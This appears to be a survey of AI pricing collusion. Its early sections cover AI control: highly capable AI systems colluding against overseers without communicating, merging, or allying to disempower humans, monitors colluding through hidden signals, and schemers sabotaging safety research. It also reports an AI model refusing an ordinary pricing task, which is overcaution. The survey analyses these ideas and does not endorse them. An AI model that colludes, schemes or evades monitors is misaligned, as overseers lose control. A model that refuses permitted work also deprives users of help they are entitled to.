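Suppose the agent switches from asking to playing in some situation and gains 3. The human has not changed behaviour, so the potential must also have risen by 3. The last term can't fall, so the human's value rises by at least 3. The agent therefore can't gain from this extra autonomy at the human's expense.

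The difficulty is in meeting the conditions. The simplest way is to give the agent and the human the same reward, and then it is hardly surprising that what helps one helps the other. Overman and Bayati treat the conditions as a specification for designers, and are mainly concerned with agents that make mistakes, as opposed to agents that scheme against their overseers. They also prove a weaker result for players whose rewards differ. If each player's reward has a private part no larger than κ, a switch to playing that benefits the agent can cost the human at most

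4κ / (1 − δ)

In the first test, the discount factor is 0.99 and an unsafe action carries a penalty of 50. With a κ of just 0.1, the human could lose up to 40. That is a worst case, but it suggests the guarantee weakens quickly once interests diverge.

Even with identical rewards, the players may not reach a safe outcome. In the same test, asking and overseeing each carry a penalty of 0.1, so oversight that always prevents the unsafe action is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 0.4%. But each is pointless without the other, so the players can get stuck in an equilibrium where the agent always plays and the human always trusts, however dangerous the situation. Overman and Bayati prove that a safe arrangement exists from which neither player would gain by switching to another safe choice, but they don't prove that learning will always lead to it.

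In tests in a simple grid world with patches of lava, violations fell from about 15% to zero during training. Another test trained two language models on tasks such as sharing access to a smart lock, with one model playing the human. The agent learned to ask at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones. Real people may be less attentive than the model that played the human.

The Oversight Game also has no third party. A pricing agent and a firm that share a reward for profit would meet both conditions even while overcharging the firm's customers.

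### Whether many AI systems would collude

Some people who work on AI safety expect highly capable AI systems to collude against humans whatever checks we set up. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued against this in 2022 and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He thinks it is a mistake to picture advanced AI as a single entity, or as a united "them". People could instead divide a large task among many systems. Some would propose plans and others would criticise them, humans would choose between the plans, and further systems would carry them out and monitor the results. He lists conditions that affect whether such systems could collude:

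| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| If one defects | The others can carry on | The scheme fails |
| Histories and goals | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Communication | Free | Restricted to a few channels |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible | One-off and hard to observe |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Partial |

Cartel theory supports much of this. Extra sellers, hidden prices and a known final round all make a price agreement harder to maintain. Drexler only needs to show that some workable arrangement prevents collusion, so his argument can hold even if many groups of AI systems would collude.

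But it matters whether people will adopt the arrangements he recommends. He argues that they are practical and often useful for other reasons, such as catching errors. This is plausible for systems that answer questions, but less so for the agents that firms use in markets, which have to remember past rounds, act over many steps and watch their rivals' prices. Many of these agents also run on models from the same few developers. Having many systems helps the overseer only if a scheme needs all of them. If a few would be enough, a larger population means more systems that could take part.

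A more basic objection applies if, say, twenty AI systems are far more intelligent than their overseers and would all do better by working together than by informing on each other. An overseer who relies on them to inform is betting that none of them will find a way for them all to cooperate. They might not even need to communicate. Each could work out how the others reason, and cooperate with those it expects to cooperate in return. They might agree in seconds on a bargain that would take human firms months, or verify each other's promises by inspecting each other's code. They could even merge into one successor built to pursue a mixture of their goals, which would remove the temptation to cheat. Secrecy and enforcement would then take almost no effort. Humans could do none of this, because we can't open our minds to inspection or follow the AI systems' reasoning well enough to know which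 of them to trust.

Even a temporary alliance between AI systems could be enough to disempower humans. Critics often argue, perhaps rightly, that AI systems with different goals are rivals for the same resources, so any alliance would last only until one member could overpower the rest. But suppose two AI systems each value full control of the future at 100 and being shut down at 0. They could agree to disempower humans and toss a coin for control, which is worth 50 to each. Both would prefer this to being shut down, even if their goals had nothing in common.

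The coin toss is much less attractive if the plan will probably fail. With a 1% chance of success, it is worth only 0.5, and an overseer could beat that by offering each system something worth 1. So the argument that collusion is inevitable depends heavily on how likely the AI systems are to succeed and on whether humans have offered them an alternative.

The claim that AI systems could easily verify each other is also open to doubt. A modern AI model is an enormous array of numbers that even its developers mostly can't interpret. Another AI system might do no better, and it would have to trust that the model it inspected was the one actually running. If AI systems did develop reliable ways to read each other's intentions, humans might be able to use the same methods to check on them. But humans might need an AI system to operate them, and that system could be part of the coalition.

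Carlsmith takes a position between the two camps. For weaker systems, he sees some value in restricting communication, rewording messages to destroy hidden signals, and planting bad outputs. For superintelligent systems, which are much better than humans at all intellectual tasks, he calls relying on untrusted AI monitors "an extremely dicey game". The monitors might have ways of colluding that no human could recognise, and humans would need help from equally capable AI systems they could trust.

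### Offering an AI system a deal

Carlsmith starts from the claim that an AI system will go rogue if its best rogue option looks better to it than its best cooperative option. Overseers can make the rogue option worse or the cooperative option better. He discusses five obstacles to rewarding cooperation: the AI may be too powerful to need anything from us; we may not know what it wants; the reward may also benefit uncooperative AI systems; the AI may not believe the offer; and the reward required may be too large.

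Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes making deals with schemers, which are AI systems that pretend to cooperate while secretly pursuing their own goals. In the post's scenario, an AI developer in March 2028 is using a system that has automated the company's software engineering. The system is a schemer, but it knows it isn't capable enough to seize power, so it mostly does its job and occasionally sabotages safety research. In December the developer deploys a more capable successor, also misaligned, which eventually takes over.

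Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks a deal with the first system could have prevented this. The system would reveal its misalignment, stop its sabotage, point out security flaws and disclose any signals that AI monitors use to collude. In return, the developer would give money to a foundation that represents the system's interests. The foundation would hold most of the money until people had better tools for judging whether the system had kept to the deal.

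The first system might accept because its alternatives are poor. Redwood Research defines an early misaligned AI as one with at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI could help its successor take over and hope for a share, but the successor may have quite different goals and no reason to repay the favour. It could try to give the successor its own goals, but it would have to do so secretly, and its developer has already failed at the same task with better resources. Unlike the successor, humans already exist and can negotiate.

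How much an overseer must offer for cooperation depends on what the system wants. If the system values resources in proportion to their quantity, a 1% chance of controlling everything is worth 1% of everything, which could be an enormous amount. If a single data centre would satisfy nine-tenths of its wishes, it should prefer a guaranteed data centre to that 1% chance. Carlsmith is most hopeful about deals with AI systems of this second kind, and with those that care mainly about the near future. Redwood Research thinks deals with the first kind may be worthwhile too, since an early system's help could greatly reduce the danger from later ones. But rival AI coalitions may also make offers, and Carlsmith notes that a bidding war would raise the amount the overseer must offer.

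An overseer who doesn't know what the system wants could offer things that are useful for almost any goal, such as computing power. The overseer could also store a copy of the system and reward it later, when researchers understand its motives better. Carlsmith argues that legal protections for all AI systems, whether or not they cooperated, could also favour cooperation, because the protections would probably be worth little after a successful takeover.

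False reports are a risk here as well. Redwood Research expects that models trained on text about such deals may sometimes come forward even though they have nothing to confess or can't ensure that they will keep the bargain while working on other tasks. It suggests paying only AI systems that really are scheming and can help.

Redwood Research considers credibility the main obstacle. It draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who identified three reasons why states fight wars that a bargain could have prevented: each has private information and a motive to misrepresent it, some issues are hard to divide, and neither side can be sure the other will keep its word. An AI system can't own property or sue for breach of contract, and has to trust that its developer will still honour the promise years later. If it expects only a 50% chance of payment, an overseer may have to offer twice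 as much. The foundation is meant to reduce this problem by letting the system trust a board of trustees instead of the developer.

Testing makes it even harder for a model to trust an overseer's offer, because researchers routinely give models false information and fake opportunities to misbehave. A model might reasonably take a generous offer for another test. The planted outputs used to keep AI monitors honest add to this problem. Carlsmith suggests setting aside a communication channel that nobody ever uses to deceive, and building a record of kept promises. He also thinks a highly capable AI system would probably recognise a sincere offer, though it would presumably recognise an insincere one too.

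Carlsmith is very wary of threatening AI systems, for both moral and practical reasons, although punishment might seem to avoid the difficulties above, since regulators rely on fines to deter firms.

Humans also become weaker partners as AI systems become more capable, because a sufficiently dominant system could take whatever humans might have offered it. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more optimistic. He draws on economic theories of how to constrain the powerful, such as the argument that a ruler with a lasting stake in a society's output has reason not to ruin it. In his model, a superintelligence that wants to acquire wealth refrains from taking everything under what he considers surprisingly weak conditions. But it might still take a great deal, and it would need a reason to keep valuing what humans produce. Carlsmith expects deals to work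 best with earlier, weaker systems, and thinks that by the time developers build a superintelligence they will probably need a mature science of shaping what it wants.

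## Simulations with pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error

Before language models could set prices, economists looked for collusion among much simpler programs. Most of these programs used Q-learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error how much each price is worth in each situation. Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. A Q-learning seller starts with no knowledge of demand or of its rival, and nobody tells it to collude.

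### How Q-learning works

The algorithm keeps a table in which each row is a state (a situation the seller might face) and each column is an action (a price it might charge). Each entry is the algorithm's current estimate of the total discounted profit it will earn if it charges that price in that state and then charges the best price it knows of in every later round. In the best-known experiment, the state is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the previous round. Each seller can choose from 15 prices, so its table has 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 15 columns, or 3,375 entries.

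After each round, the algorithm corrects a single entry, the one for the state it was in and the price it charged:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × best entry in the next row)

The next row is for the prices the sellers have just charged, and δ is the discount factor. The learning rate, α, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much weight the algorithm gives to its latest experience.

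Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, and both sellers charged 1.78 in the last round. The seller's entry for staying at 1.78 is 638 and its entry for undercutting to 1.62 is 640, so it undercuts. It earns about 35 that round, compared with 32 if it had stayed. But the best entry in the next row is only 600, because in the past these prices have led to a price war. The corrected entry is

0.85 × 640 + 0.15 × (35 + 0.95 × 600) ≈ 635

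Undercutting now looks worse than staying at 1.78, so the next time both sellers have charged 1.78, this one will leave its price alone.

An algorithm that always chose the highest entry might never learn that another price was better, so the algorithms sometimes pick a price at random, which researchers call exploration. In the same experiment, the algorithms began by choosing every price at random and gradually explored less. With the main settings, an algorithm picked a random price 67% of the time after 100,000 rounds and 2% of the time after a million.

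### Prices and punishments among Q-learning sellers

Calvano and colleagues ran this experiment in the Bertrand market that Fish and colleagues later used, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. The algorithms could choose from 15 evenly spaced prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and ended each session once neither algorithm had changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 consecutive rounds.

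Nearly all sessions finished, after about 400,000 to several million rounds, depending on how much the algorithms explored. The average profit gain was between 0.70 and 0.90 across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, and 0.85 with the main settings. The two sellers settled on the same constant price in 28% of sessions and on different constant prices in 37%. In the rest, they moved through a repeating cycle of prices.

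To find out why neither seller undercut the other, the researchers waited until both algorithms had settled, then forced one to cut its price for a single round to the level that would earn it the most in that round. Both algorithms then went back to following their tables. The rival responded by cutting its own price, and the two usually returned to their earlier prices over the next five to seven rounds. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54. The price war made the first cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and reduced the discounted profit of the seller that made it by 3% to 4% on average.

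After a small forced price cut, both algorithms lowered their prices further in the next round before raising them again. This is hard to explain as prices drifting back to their earlier level, because they would then have risen immediately.

The algorithms never learned a grim trigger, and strategies that forgive a deviation did better. The algorithms explored so much that, under a grim trigger, one seller would soon have undercut the other by accident, and both would then have charged low prices until further accidents brought prices back up.

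Calvano and colleagues also checked whether high prices disappeared when theory says they should. An algorithm without memory can't punish a rival, and its profit gain was slightly above 0.12, the level two sellers would reach by rounding the competitive price up to the next available price. Lowering the discount factor to 0.35, just below the threshold for stable collusion at the monopoly price, reduced the profit gain to 0.16. The algorithms therefore passed the test that Waltman and Kaymak's had failed. Other changes to the market made less difference.

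| Change to the market | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's cost is half the other's | 0.76 |
| Demand varies at random | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 0.60 |
| 100 possible prices | 0.70 |

The profit gain fell with three sellers partly because the algorithms learned less well. A third seller enlarges the table to about 50,000 entries, so the algorithm visits each one less often. With more exploration, the profit gain for three sellers rose to nearly 0.75. In early laboratory experiments, by contrast, human sellers rarely colluded in groups of three and almost never in groups of four or more, though some later experiments found more collusion.

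In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) studied sellers who take turns setting prices. Each seller's price stays fixed while the other responds, as in Maskin and Tirole's older theory of price competition. When the sellers had only a few prices to choose from, Klein's algorithms learned collusive equilibria. With more prices, they increasingly ended up in cycles in which prices typically fell in small steps and then jumped back up, but average prices were still above the competitive level. In *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence*, Ballestero (2021) extended Klein's model to costs that change over time and again found prices above the competitive level. Taking turns may make coordination easier, since each seller can see a price its rival is committed to. Calvano and colleagues considered this assumption of commitment doubtful for software that can change a price at any moment.

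### Whether slow learning makes the results irrelevant

With mid-range settings, the algorithms needed 850,000 rounds on average. That is about eight years if a round lasts five minutes, and more than 2,300 years if a firm changes its price once a day.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined how Q-learning works and concluded that there was "no immediate reason for alarm". The 2026 journal version maintains that Q-learning can find collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective. With the discount factor at 0.95 a round, a profit 200 rounds away is worth less than 0.01% of the same profit today, so a seller who discounts profits at this rate would not experiment for hundreds of thousands of rounds to reach it. Den Boer and his co-authors also object that the simulations commit all competitors to the same algorithm. A real firm could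 choose different software, or replace software that was losing money.

Calvano and colleagues anticipated part of this. Their algorithms began to earn above-competitive profits long before their behavior settled, and firms could train an algorithm in a simulation, where a session takes a few seconds. But what an algorithm learns with one rival may not help much with another. When the researchers paired trained algorithms with new partners and turned off exploration, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Even that recovery would take months in a market with five-minute rounds, and each seller would have an incentive to replace its algorithm in the meantime.

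Later work has mostly strengthened the doubts about whether collusion learned in training would carry over to a real market. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) describes exploration in these experiments as a "costless pre-game", because the researchers judge the algorithms only on what they earn at the end. It also cites a study by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which algorithms stopped colluding and priced competitively when they faced opponents they had not trained with. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, add that there is little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices.

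Long training is also one reason researchers turned to language models. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues note that Q-learning sellers need long training and that competitors may exploit them, and ask whether AI systems without these weaknesses also reach high prices.

### Whether poor exploration explains the high prices

Another criticism is that the algorithms have failed to learn to compete rather than learned to collude. Abada and Lambin argue this in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023). According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), they attribute the apparent collusion to imperfect exploration, not to sophistication in the algorithms.

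For example, suppose a seller has no memory and no concern for the future, and can charge only 1.47 or 1.93. Its table has one entry for each price. Both sellers now charge 1.93 and earn 34 each. The seller's entry for 1.47 is 22, which it earned when both prices were low. That number is out of date, because the seller would earn 37 if it undercut its rival now. With a learning rate of 0.15, one try raises the entry from 22 to only about 24. The seller would have to try the low price ten times, while its rival stayed at 1.93, before the low price looked better. If it rarely explores, that may take a very long time.

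The problem arises because the algorithm corrects only the entry for the price the seller actually charged. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports that Asker and colleagues traced high prices in simulations to this feature. Other researchers proved that collusion disappears in their model if the algorithm corrects every entry after each round, using what each price would have earned. In the example, the seller would then quickly learn that 1.47 earns 37. A real seller could correct every entry this way only with a good estimate of demand.

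Calvano, Calzolari and their co-authors replied to Asker and colleagues in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*. They call collusion genuine if it depends on punishment, and spurious if the sellers have just not discovered that undercutting is profitable. They argue that Asker and colleagues studied algorithms that explore mechanically, whereas their own explore at random. In their view, algorithms that correct one entry at a time still learn genuinely collusive strategies when exploration is random.

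The 2020 evidence suggests that out-of-date entries don't fully explain the high prices, at least for the algorithms tested. Such entries should keep prices high whether or not a seller can remember its rival's last price, yet algorithms without memory priced almost competitively. Out-of-date entries also don't explain why a rival would respond to a forced price cut with a price war that makes the cut unprofitable. But each seller's learned strategy was the best possible response to the other's in only about half of the sessions, although the average loss from this was just 0.2%. The sellers' responses were less reliable in situations they seldom met.

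Findings on how the amount of exploration affects collusion appear to conflict. Calvano and colleagues found that profit gains tended to be highest when the algorithms explored extensively and learned slowly. Bichler and colleagues cite a study of Q-learning sellers in which enough exploration eliminated collusion. Both findings may be right, because Calvano and colleagues' algorithms explore a great deal at first and then almost stop. A seller that kept trying random prices would keep disrupting any arrangement it had reached with its rival.

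High prices among Q-learning sellers are easy to reproduce, but researchers now have reason to check how the algorithm explores before calling the result collusion. A regulator could end spurious collusion by requiring algorithms that learn better, but this might make genuine collusion worse.

### Trading algorithms

Slow learning is less of an obstacle in financial markets, where millions of trades can happen within days or even hours. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which Q-learning algorithms act as speculators with private information about an asset's value. The other participants are a market maker who sets the price, investors who ignore the information, and "noise traders" who place random orders.

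Speculators collude by trading less. Suppose two of them know that a share priced at 100 is worth 112, and every share they buy pushes the price up by 0.10. If each maximises its own profit, each buys 40 shares, the price rises to 108, and each earns 40 × 4 = 160. If each buys only 30, the price rises to 106 and each earns 30 × 6 = 180. As in a Cournot market, each has an incentive to cheat, because a speculator that bought 45 shares while the other bought 30 would earn 202.5.

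Collusion in this example also harms other investors, because it makes the price a less accurate guide to what the share is worth. The price moves 8 of the 12 units towards the share's true value when the speculators compete, but only 6 when they collude. In simulations by Dou and colleagues, collusion likewise made prices less informative, and it also reduced liquidity, which is the ease of trading without moving the price.

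The algorithms earned above-competitive profits when noise in the market was low or high, but not in between. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, explains that two mechanisms produced this pattern. With little noise, the algorithms learned price-trigger strategies much like those in Green and Porter's theory, except that the punishment was a spell of aggressive trading.

With a lot of noise, the price reveals little about what other speculators have done, so triggers no longer work. Instead, the algorithms gave up on aggressive trading after bad luck, which the researchers call over-pruning. Suppose an aggressive trade earns 10 on average and a cautious one earns 8. The algorithm's entry for aggressive trading is correct at 10, but then one such trade loses 50. With a learning rate of 0.15 and no weight on later rounds, the entry falls to 1, and the algorithm switches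 to cautious trading. It won't discover its mistake unless it explores. If the trade had instead earned 70, the entry would have risen to 19, the algorithm would have kept trading aggressively, and further results would have brought the estimate back towards 10. Only underestimates last, and cautious trades are less exposed to them because a smaller position gains and loses less.

Goldstein calls the low-noise case "artificial intelligence" and the high-noise case "artificial stupidity". Only the first is collusion under the narrower definition, although other traders bear similar costs in both. A regulator who made trading less transparent to disrupt the triggers might add too much noise and replace the first case with the second.

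Anand, Kazinnik and their co-authors found a similar bias in a quite different simulation. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, they had Q-learning investors decide whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund. All of the investors withdrew even when the fund's investments were sound. The researchers attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which a learner avoids an option after early bad experiences. Over-pruning thus seems to be a general weakness of Q-learning. Its effects depend on the market, since it raises profits among speculators but caused a run on the mutual fund.

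The main difficulty in applying results from such simulations to real markets is that what an algorithm learns depends on the opponents and conditions it meets, as the experiment with new partners showed, and real trading firms use software that the simulations don't include. Goldstein argues that the results should carry over well because an algorithm, unlike a human volunteer, doesn't know that it is in an experiment. This is true of Q-learning, but it doesn't remove the main difficulty.

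### Traders that plan ahead

Ordinary Q-learning reacts to past results. Dou, Goldstein and Ji have since studied algorithms with a planning module, which predicts how a trade now will change the market later. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market that also contains positive-feedback investors, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. If the speculators receive good news, they can buy together, push the price above the asset's true value, and then sell to these investors. They can do the reverse with bad news.

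Creating a bubble together is harder to coordinate than trading cautiously. Once a large bubble has formed, each speculator wants to sell before the others do, so a plan that suited all of them at the start no longer does. And if no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish a speculator who deviated from the plan. In the simulations, the planning algorithms overcame both problems by learning more elaborate price-trigger rules, again without communicating. When feedback trading was strong, they learned to create bubbles and profit from them, which made prices much less stable.

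According to Goldstein, the simpler algorithms did not behave this way in the same market, so better planning made the outcome worse for other investors. But in the high-noise market, the speculators were cautious by mistake, and better learning would have helped the other investors.

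## Laboratory experiments with language models that set prices

A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about markets, so it doesn't need the long training of a Q-learning seller. It usually settles on a price within a few dozen or a few hundred rounds. But its prices are harder to interpret. A model may charge a high price because it has worked out that doing so is profitable, because it is repeating something from its training text, or because of how its instructions are worded.

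### What the agent sees and whether it can price at all

In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, the prompt gave each agent the cost, the market history and a price above which no customer would buy. The researchers set this limit at random between 1.5 and 2.5 times the monopoly price. The agents never saw the demand formula. Each agent kept notes in two text files, one for plans and one for insights, and rewrote both every round. The researchers also multiplied all prices by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, in case the model favoured particular numbers. The prices below are on the original scale.

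Fish and colleagues first tested five models from 2023 as the only seller in the market, with three runs each, because high prices would mean little if a model couldn't find the best price even without a rival. GPT-4 found the monopoly price every time, and after the first 100 rounds it earned at least 99% of the maximum profit in nearly every round. None of the other models found it. Llama 2 couldn't follow the response template, and Claude 2.1 refused the task in two of its three runs, once on the grounds that its advice might "take advantage of consumers". In further tests, GPT-4 found the monopoly price in 12 of 12 runs when it kept both text files, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them after every round.

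### The effect of a few phrases

The main experiment compared two prompts. Both began with the same instruction to maximise long-run profit, then told the agent to explore different pricing strategies. The first, called the profit prompt here, added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second, the undercutting prompt, suggested trying risky or aggressive options and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

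The experiment used each prompt in 21 runs with two GPT-4 agents. With the profit prompt, the sellers' combined profit in the last 50 rounds was close to the monopoly level. With the undercutting prompt, prices were clearly lower but still averaged 1.69, compared with a competitive price of 1.47, and the profit gain was about 0.55.

The remark about lower prices gave the agents no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether undercutting a competitor typically leads to more sales, agents with either prompt said yes 20 times out of 20. The wording seems to have changed what the agents focused on.

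When the two sellers used different prompts, both still earned more than they would have under competition, but the seller with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more than its rival. Firms may therefore be tempted to choose more aggressive prompts, just as they are tempted to cut prices. Experiments that give both sellers the same prompt leave out this temptation.

Prices also stayed high when demand varied randomly and when the products differed in quality. Fish and colleagues then changed the undercutting prompt to say that profit sooner is always preferable to profit later. In theory this should make collusion harder, but the average price stayed at 1.69, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the agents think about it more.

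Auctions gave a similar result. Two GPT-4 agents repeatedly bid for an item that both valued equally, with the higher bidder winning and paying its own bid. Competition should push bids up to the item's full value, leaving the agents no profit. When told that lower bids mean lower payments, each agent earned 11.5% of the item's value per auction on average, so the auctioneer lost nearly a quarter of the revenue. When told instead that higher bids win more often, each agent earned only 0.6%.

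### Whether the agents fear a price war

The agents' plans from the main experiment contained 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. About 60% of the sentences about avoiding price wars came from agents with the profit prompt, which had also led to higher prices. Fish and colleagues then tested whether changing the text would change the price.

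The researchers went back to early rounds of the finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights, and had it choose a price again. Across 3,024 trials, the new price was on average 0.039 higher than the original. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, the price was 0.038 lower. Both changes were modest, around 4% of the monopoly markup. Erasing the insights can't explain them, because the researchers did that in both tests and the prices moved in opposite directions.

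The agents act on plans to avoid a price war, but their rivals might not start one. Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price followed its rival's previous price in the later rounds. With the profit prompt, a rival's price cut of 0.10 was associated with a cut of only about 0.01 by the agent in the next round, and about half of any change in an agent's own price carried over to the following round. With the undercutting prompt, the corresponding cut was about 0.002. The results are consistent with reward and punishment, as the researchers say, but the punishment looks far too mild to deter price cuts.

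Suppose both sellers charge 1.93 and one permanently cuts its price to 1.66. If the other responded at the average rate for the profit prompt, it would lower its price only to about 1.88, and the seller that cut first would earn about 39 a round instead of 34. Agents may respond more strongly to a large cut than to the small movements in the data, and forcing one seller to deviate, as Calvano and colleagues did with Q-learning, would test this better. Still, these data suggest that the high prices depend more on the agents expecting a price war than on a real threat of one, and that expectation can last a long time if neither agent tests it.

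### Agents with different patience or data

Most of these runs used two identical agents. Keppo and colleagues studied agents that differ, using a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which firms can run on their own computers. They kept the same market and ran each setting ten times. A run ended when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

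The prompt gave each agent a discount factor. Two patient agents, with a factor of 0.95, settled at an average price of 1.80, which is 22% above the competitive price. Two impatient agents, with a factor of 0, settled at the competitive price. When the researchers paired a patient agent with an impatient one, the average price was 1.62, which is 10% above the competitive price. In a typical run, the impatient agent planned to price slightly below its rival whenever the rival raised its price. The patient agent settled at 1.65 and explained that it was avoiding a price war with a rival that charged about 1.60.

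The price was lower still, at 7% above the competitive level, when one agent saw both sellers' past prices and the other saw only its own results. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the agent with less data chose 1.60 and stayed there. The better-informed agent tried a higher price, got no response, and eventually settled at 1.55. This fits the theory that a seller can safely cheat a rival who can't see its prices. It also suggests a simpler explanation, that an agent can't follow a price increase it can't see. Hiding prices might therefore help buyers even if the agents never punish each other.

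The results for patience depend on the model treating the discount factor in its prompt as a real preference. A firm that wants profit quickly can say so in the prompt, but the agent itself loses nothing by waiting. Keppo and colleagues reasonably reply that firms will also configure their agents through prompts, so the effect of the instruction is worth knowing. They also confirmed that DeepSeek's prices rose with the stated discount factor. But Fish and colleagues' agents did not respond to a verbal instruction to prefer early profits. A smaller test with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gave stranger results.

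In that test, two impatient GPT-5-mini agents charged about 1.05, barely above cost, and would have earned about 2 a round each. Impatience can't explain this, because a seller that cared only about the current round could have more than tripled its profit by raising its price to 1.33. Two patient agents charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price of 1.93. At that price each earns about 24 a round, hardly more than the 22 it would earn under competition.

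Pairs with unequal patience charged 2.00 on average, and pairs with unequal data charged 2.09. Keppo and colleagues count this as weaker collusion because these prices are below 2.31. But if both sellers charged about the average, they would earn 32 or 33 a round, nearly as much as a monopolist. With this model, the differences between the agents may therefore have made collusion more profitable. Each setting had only five runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but buyers paid more than the monopoly price in all three cases.

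### A language model against a Q-learning seller

Keppo and colleagues also paired a patient DeepSeek agent with a Q-learning seller that had already trained against a copy of itself. Their prices never settled within 1,000 rounds. The language model at first held its price steady, and its stated aim was to foster cooperation, but the Q-learning seller kept jumping between prices. The language model then lowered its price to stay competitive. By the last round, the lower of the two prices averaged 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learning seller had stopped learning, and 8% above it when the seller was still learning.

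The researchers conclude that mixing algorithms disrupts collusion because a Q-learning seller can't interpret the language model's signals. But Calvano and colleagues found that Q-learning sellers also coordinate badly with unfamiliar Q-learning sellers, so the unfamiliar partner may have mattered more than the difference in technology. An 8% markup is also about what two language models reached with unequal data, so the failure to settle did not protect buyers any better.

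*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) examines whether a firm gains by using a language model when its rivals use standard learning algorithms. In the markets it studies, language models gave their owners a profit advantage, through mechanisms that varied by setting. If that holds more widely, firms will have a reason to switch to language models, and the mix of the two technologies may not last.

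### More than two sellers

Keppo and colleagues found that the average price fell from 2.00 with three DeepSeek agents to 1.63 with four and 1.51 with five. They report that these prices were 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive price, and conclude that collusion breaks down as sellers are added, as the theory predicts.

However, they measure all of these prices against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Competition is stronger with more sellers, so the benchmark should fall. The demand formula gives the following comparison.

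| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that number | Increase reported | Increase over the right benchmark | Average rounds to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 36% | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 11% | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 3% | 15% | Never settled |

Four agents raised prices by about the same percentage as two did. The reported price for five agents is the lowest in the final round, so they raised prices by at least 15%. Extra sellers slowed the agents down and made their prices less stable, but they helped buyers less than it appears from the reported figures.

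In theory, a third seller should make collusion harder, but the three agents settled on 2.00, exactly the monopoly price for three sellers in this market. One agent justified the price by saying it matched what competitors were charging. Because 2.00 is also a round number, agents looking for a price to agree on may have found the monopoly price by luck.

### Sellers that use different companies' models

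Firms in the same market may well buy pricing software built on different models. Keppo and colleagues paired their usual DeepSeek model with a smaller, 14-billion-parameter version. The pair took more than twice as long to settle on a price as two equal models did, but the price was almost as high, at 21% above the competitive level. In a typical run, the larger model kept its price steady early on while the smaller one experimented and then learned to follow. Once the smaller model had settled at 1.80 or above, the larger one cut its price to 1.75. At prices of 1.75 and 1.80, the larger model would earn about 34 a round and the smaller one 30.

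In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) mixed models from four companies: Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek. Each market had four sellers, with a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The models were the cheapest their companies offered in September 2026, with reasoning turned off or set to a minimum. The prompt was a shortened version of Fish and colleagues' profit prompt. Each of the eleven combinations of models had 20 runs of 200 rounds, and the table shows nine of these combinations.

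| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 of 20 |
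| 1 of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

Results differed greatly between models, even with the same prompt and market. The GPT sellers' prices drifted above the monopoly level in 14 of the 20 runs and drove customers away, so both buyers and sellers lost. This gave the sellers a negative profit gain, which could be mistaken for a sign of fierce competition.

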